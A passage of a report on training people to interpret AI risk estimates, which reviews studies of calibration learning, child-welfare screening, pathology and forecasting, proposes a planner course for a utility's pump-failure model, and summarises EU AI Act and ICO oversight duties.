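Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people online. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident the AI was. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

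Each participant worked with one of four AIs:

| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

The task was easier than it sounds, because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The experiment's settings imply that the overconfident AI was right about 26% of the time when it stated 70%, and about 95% of the time when it stated 80%. Participants only had to find the cut-off between the two. A planner who has to learn that a stated 85% means 70% must notice 15 extra failures in 100, which is much harder.

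Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities, in an equation of the same form as the calibration line for the pump model:

log-odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

Baseline trust, b, determines how often a person expects the AI to be right when it states 50%. Sensitivity to confidence, w, determines how much that expectation changes with the stated figure. At the start, b averaged 0.60, so people treated a stated 50% as about 65%, and w averaged 0.69. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 among those with the overconfident AI, so they treated a stated 50% as about 13%.

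After each round, the person subtracts the expected accuracy from the result, coded 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The value of b changes by this gap times a learning rate, and w changes by the gap times a learning rate and the log-odds of the stated confidence. Suppose the overconfident AI states 90% and is wrong. A new participant would have expected it to be right 89% of the time, so the gap is −0.89. At that group's average learning rates, b falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59. After this one mistake, the participant treats a stated 50% as 55% instead of 65%.

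A trainer can use the distinction between baseline trust and sensitivity to find out what a planner is getting wrong. A planner who discounts every figure has too little baseline trust, while one who reacts in much the same way to 20% and 85% has too little sensitivity. Telling the second planner to trust the model more won't help.

With the reversed AI, 44% of participants failed to learn, meaning they got no more than 60% right over the last 20 rounds. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% failed. Most of the people who failed had stopped using the confidence figure instead of reading it in reverse. Planners could face a reversed figure if their software sorts pumps by its confidence in a label such as "no fault". The utility should change the display rather than wait for planners to work it out.

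### Fifty outcomes in nine minutes

Participants typically finished the experiment in about nine minutes. At the utility, only about five pumps a month get an estimate of 85%, and each outcome takes up to 30 days to be known. A planner would need a silent trial of ten months to see 50 outcomes at that level. Once crews act on the list, they leave only ten such pumps alone each year, so seeing 50 outcomes would take five years.

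Planners can learn the wrong lesson from the outcomes they do see. In the second year, crews repaired most of the pumps with an estimate of 85%, so a planner who learned as the participants did would conclude that an 85% estimate means a risk of about 12%.

Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder. They also point out that participants had no chance to judge the dots for themselves, and that a single session can't show whether the learning lasts.

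They suggest that if people can correct for a badly calibrated AI, developers may be able to give calibration less priority. That seems a bad arrangement for an employer, because every new planner would have to learn the correction, and everyone would have to relearn it when the supplier released a new version. The utility could instead recalibrate the model once, or at least give planners the reliability table on their first day.

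### What call screeners know that the model doesn't

Planners also need to know when to disagree with an estimate that is right on average. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors who used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

The workers often knew things about a family that the county's records didn't show. In one case, the score seemed to be high mainly because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Several referrals in a row can raise a score, and screeners sometimes learned on the phone that the callers were separated parents reporting each other. Workers also once investigated a family even though its score was low, because the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting the child.

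An earlier analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county's workers could reliably detect and override mistaken scores. The interviews suggest how they did it, though they can't show how often the workers' extra information led to a better decision.

Workers had received little training beyond how to run the tool and view the score. The county deliberately told them little about the model because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So they taught themselves by betting on what a score would be before looking at it, and some ran the tool with and without a family member to see what changed.

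This gave them a partly accurate understanding of the score. They correctly believed that repeated referrals and younger victims raised it. They also thought that adding people to a report raised the score, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators but not of children. Some thought the type of allegation had little or no effect, although the model had used it since 2018. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 when nothing seemed to have changed.

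A worker can't tell whether a fact is new information without knowing what the model has already used. A screener who raises a concern because of a parent's criminal record may be counting the record twice. If the utility's model has only vibration data, a mechanic's report of a leaking seal is a good reason to depart from its estimate, but a high vibration reading is not, because the estimate already reflects it.

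Some workers felt pressure to agree with the tool, and better knowledge wouldn't have removed it. Managers reviewed how often staff overrode mandatory investigations, and some workers said they had followed high scores against their own judgement. Workers who sent in comments about doubtful scores felt that the replies were mostly defences of the tool, and some gave up. If an employer trains staff to question estimates but counts every override against them, they will probably follow the estimates anyway.

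Workers' accounts of their behaviour weren't fully reliable. One screener told researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers watched the same screener switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. A test of training should therefore measure people's decisions rather than ask them how they use the tool.

### What practice and instruction change

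Some of this judgement seems teachable. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, ran a randomised online experiment in which novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's predictions. "Critical use" means weighing a prediction against knowledge the model doesn't have. With practice, the novices' disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they drew on the case descriptions, which the model couldn't use.

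Novices who learn to decide like experienced workers could pick up their mistakes as well as their skill. But expert judgement may be the best available standard, because child-welfare workers rarely find out what would have happened if they had decided differently. The county's own staff could help to set that standard. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes work with Allegheny staff to design training materials, partly because the staff cared about a child's immediate safety while the model predicted events over a much longer period.

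Practice with an AI can also improve people's unaided judgement. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) randomly varied whether novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans had AI help during training, during later cases, or both. Those who had the AI only during training were more accurate and better calibrated when they later worked alone. This is useful for planners, who need an independent opinion to notice a bad estimate.

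Explaining a confidence score doesn't ensure that people will use it. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, gave eight French pathologists a video tutorial and a written guide to an AI system. The pathologists then examined 115 slides of throat tissue with and without its help. For each slide, the system showed a diagnosis, a confidence percentage and the label "high" or "low".

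The AI helped overall, raising the share of invasive cancers detected from 83% to 89%. But in 19 readings, involving only six slides, both the AI and the pathologist missed a cancer. The AI's confidence was low on all six slides. In five of the 19 readings, the same pathologist had correctly identified the cancer without AI. The less experienced pathologists were more likely to accept a badly wrong diagnosis despite the AI's low confidence. Pathologists also overruled the AI on cancers it had correctly identified, even though its confidence was usually high. The difference by experience is uncertain because there were so few readers and slides, but the tutorial didn't make everyone heed the confidence score.

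Lessons in natural frequencies have produced clearer gains. In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a computer tutorial of less than two hours that taught people to turn the percentages in a problem into counts. These people improved more, and kept the skill for longer, than a group that learned to put the percentages into Bayes' theorem. In later research, medical students who had practised on simple problems then solved 40% of problems about a test with three possible results, and 81% of problems with two tests.

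These lessons used written problems that supplied every number. A planner whose screen already shows how many alerts were right does not need to work that out. The exercise is still worth an hour because it shows why most alerts can be false even when the model is working as intended.

The best evidence that a short course can improve probability estimates for several months comes from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers either to a course lasting an hour or less or to no course. Lessons included starting from base rates, updating on new evidence and the difference between calibration and resolution. The volunteers then forecast political and economic events for about nine months.

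In each of the four years, the trained group's Brier scores were 6% to 12% better, and the group was still ahead at the end of the year. When trained forecasters recorded which lessons they had used, using comparison cases and base rates was associated with the most accurate forecasts. Returning for another year didn't by itself make people more accurate.

Both groups could see their own scores and rankings, so the experiment measured the effect of the course, not of the scoring. The forecasters were unusually well educated volunteers, and the analysis left out people who answered few questions. The forecasters also produced their own estimates, whereas a planner has to decide what to do with a model's estimates.

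### A short programme for the utility

The utility could build a half-day course from the silent year's records, so that planners see each outcome immediately instead of waiting a month.

1. Planners restate five estimates in full, giving the event, the period, the group of pumps and the assumption that nobody intervenes.
2. They use counts to work out how many alerts will be right in the present fleet, and in a newer fleet where only 1% of pumps fail.
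3. They go through 50 past alerts. For each one, they write down their own probability of failure, look at the model's, revise their figure if they wish, and then see what happened.
4. They choose between doing nothing, inspecting and repairing for ten pumps with different costs. Some of the case notes contain facts that the model lacked, and others repeat facts it had already used.

The third exercise should use 50 random alerts, which would include about 17 failures and six pumps at 85%. Fifty predictions picked at random would include only about two failures and perhaps one pump at 85%. The trainer needs to explain why the exercise uses alerts, or planners may think that a third of the whole fleet fails every month.

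In the fourth exercise, the trainer should grade the decision rather than its outcome. A planner who orders a pump inspection at an estimated risk of 30% has chosen well given the utility's costs, even if the pump turns out to be sound.

After the course, planners keep adding their own estimates to the shared prediction log before they look at the model's. Suppose that one planner judges 100 of the silent year's alerts, of which 35 were followed by a failure. These are invented results:

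| Planner's estimate | Pumps | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 25 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 |

The planner's Brier score is 0.25, worse than the 0.23 from saying 35% every time, but the planner did separate riskier pumps from safer ones. Someone who saw this record and said 50% instead of 80% would have scored 0.21.

For live cases, the utility should score planners' estimates only for pumps that crews left alone. Most of these pumps will have low estimates, so planners will still need records from the silent trial to practise with high ones. The scores should be private or shared only for learning. If they affected pay, planners would have a reason to record the model's figure as their own.

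The competence test could consist of 30 written cases. The estimate is sound in 20, and in the other ten the notes contain a good reason to doubt it, such as a sensor that failed last week or a repair since the last reading. Planners choose an action and give a reason. The utility has to mark the two groups separately, because a planner who followed the model every time would get 20 out of 30 without noticing any problems. If the pass mark is eight out of the ten doubtful cases, someone who tossed a coin on each would pass that part about 5% of the time.

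Each part has some support, but none of the evidence comes from planners at work:

| Part | Closest evidence | Untested at work |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises with counts | People solve more written problems | Whether they choose better actions |
| Replaying past cases | Online participants learned from 50 quick outcomes | Whether the learning carries over to live cases |
| Scoring one's own estimates | Trained forecasters did better, but both groups saw scores | Whether the scoring itself helps |
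| Competence test | Experiments with wrong AI advice in written cases | Whether those who pass make better decisions |

The utility could test the programme by first training half its planners, chosen at random. Failure counts probably wouldn't show whether the training had worked. If each half of the fleet would otherwise have 120 failures in a year, a 10% improvement would prevent 12, but chance alone often produces a difference of 15 or more. Giving both groups the same written cases would show sooner whether the course had changed their decisions. Repeating this written test six months later, and after every new model version, would show whether the gains had lasted.

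### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers fast-tracked them to postpone the deadlines for high-risk systems before the original date of 2 August 2026 arrived. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes to the Act's text.

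| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support AI literacy among staff (Article 4) | February 2025, amended July 2026 |
| Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
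| Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in use (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The literacy duty therefore already applies to a European utility with a pump model, whether or not the model is high-risk. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers must still take measures to develop their staff's knowledge, but since July they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. A competence test goes further than Article 4 requires.

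The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply. This report describes them as the EU adopted them in 2024. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay first among the changes for companies to prioritise. The duties will apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness and acting as a safety component in the water supply. A model that only helps to schedule pump maintenance may fall outside the list, but one that protects the supply from a dangerous failure could fall within it. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the duties will apply from August 2028.

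From those dates, a lender or utility with a high-risk system will need to show that the people overseeing it are competent. Test results on realistic cases would be better evidence than a course attendance list, though Article 26 doesn't prescribe an exam. The article requires authority as well as competence, so a loan officer who can recognise a bad estimate but isn't allowed to overrule it doesn't meet the standard.

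Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published guidance for organisations whose staff use AI output in decisions about people. It would apply to a loan officer or a caseworker rather than a pump planner. As of April 2024, ICO's *Task 5* advised employers to teach these staff the basics of machine learning, the uncertainty in statistical results, and how to read signs of that uncertainty, such as confidence intervals. It also covered the dangers of trusting a system too much and of dismissing it out of distrust.

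The ICO wants staff to apply a result to the individual case "rather than uniformly across decision recipients". A loan officer could take this as permission to overrule the model on a hunch, which would lose the benefit of a calibrated estimate. A safer rule would require anyone who departs from an estimate to write down a relevant fact the model didn't have, such as a new job the applicant started after their records were last updated.

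Staff can follow that rule only if they know what data the model uses. The ICO's checklist says staff should understand how the input data relate to the prediction. Allegheny's screeners had to work this out by guessing scores and rerunning cases.
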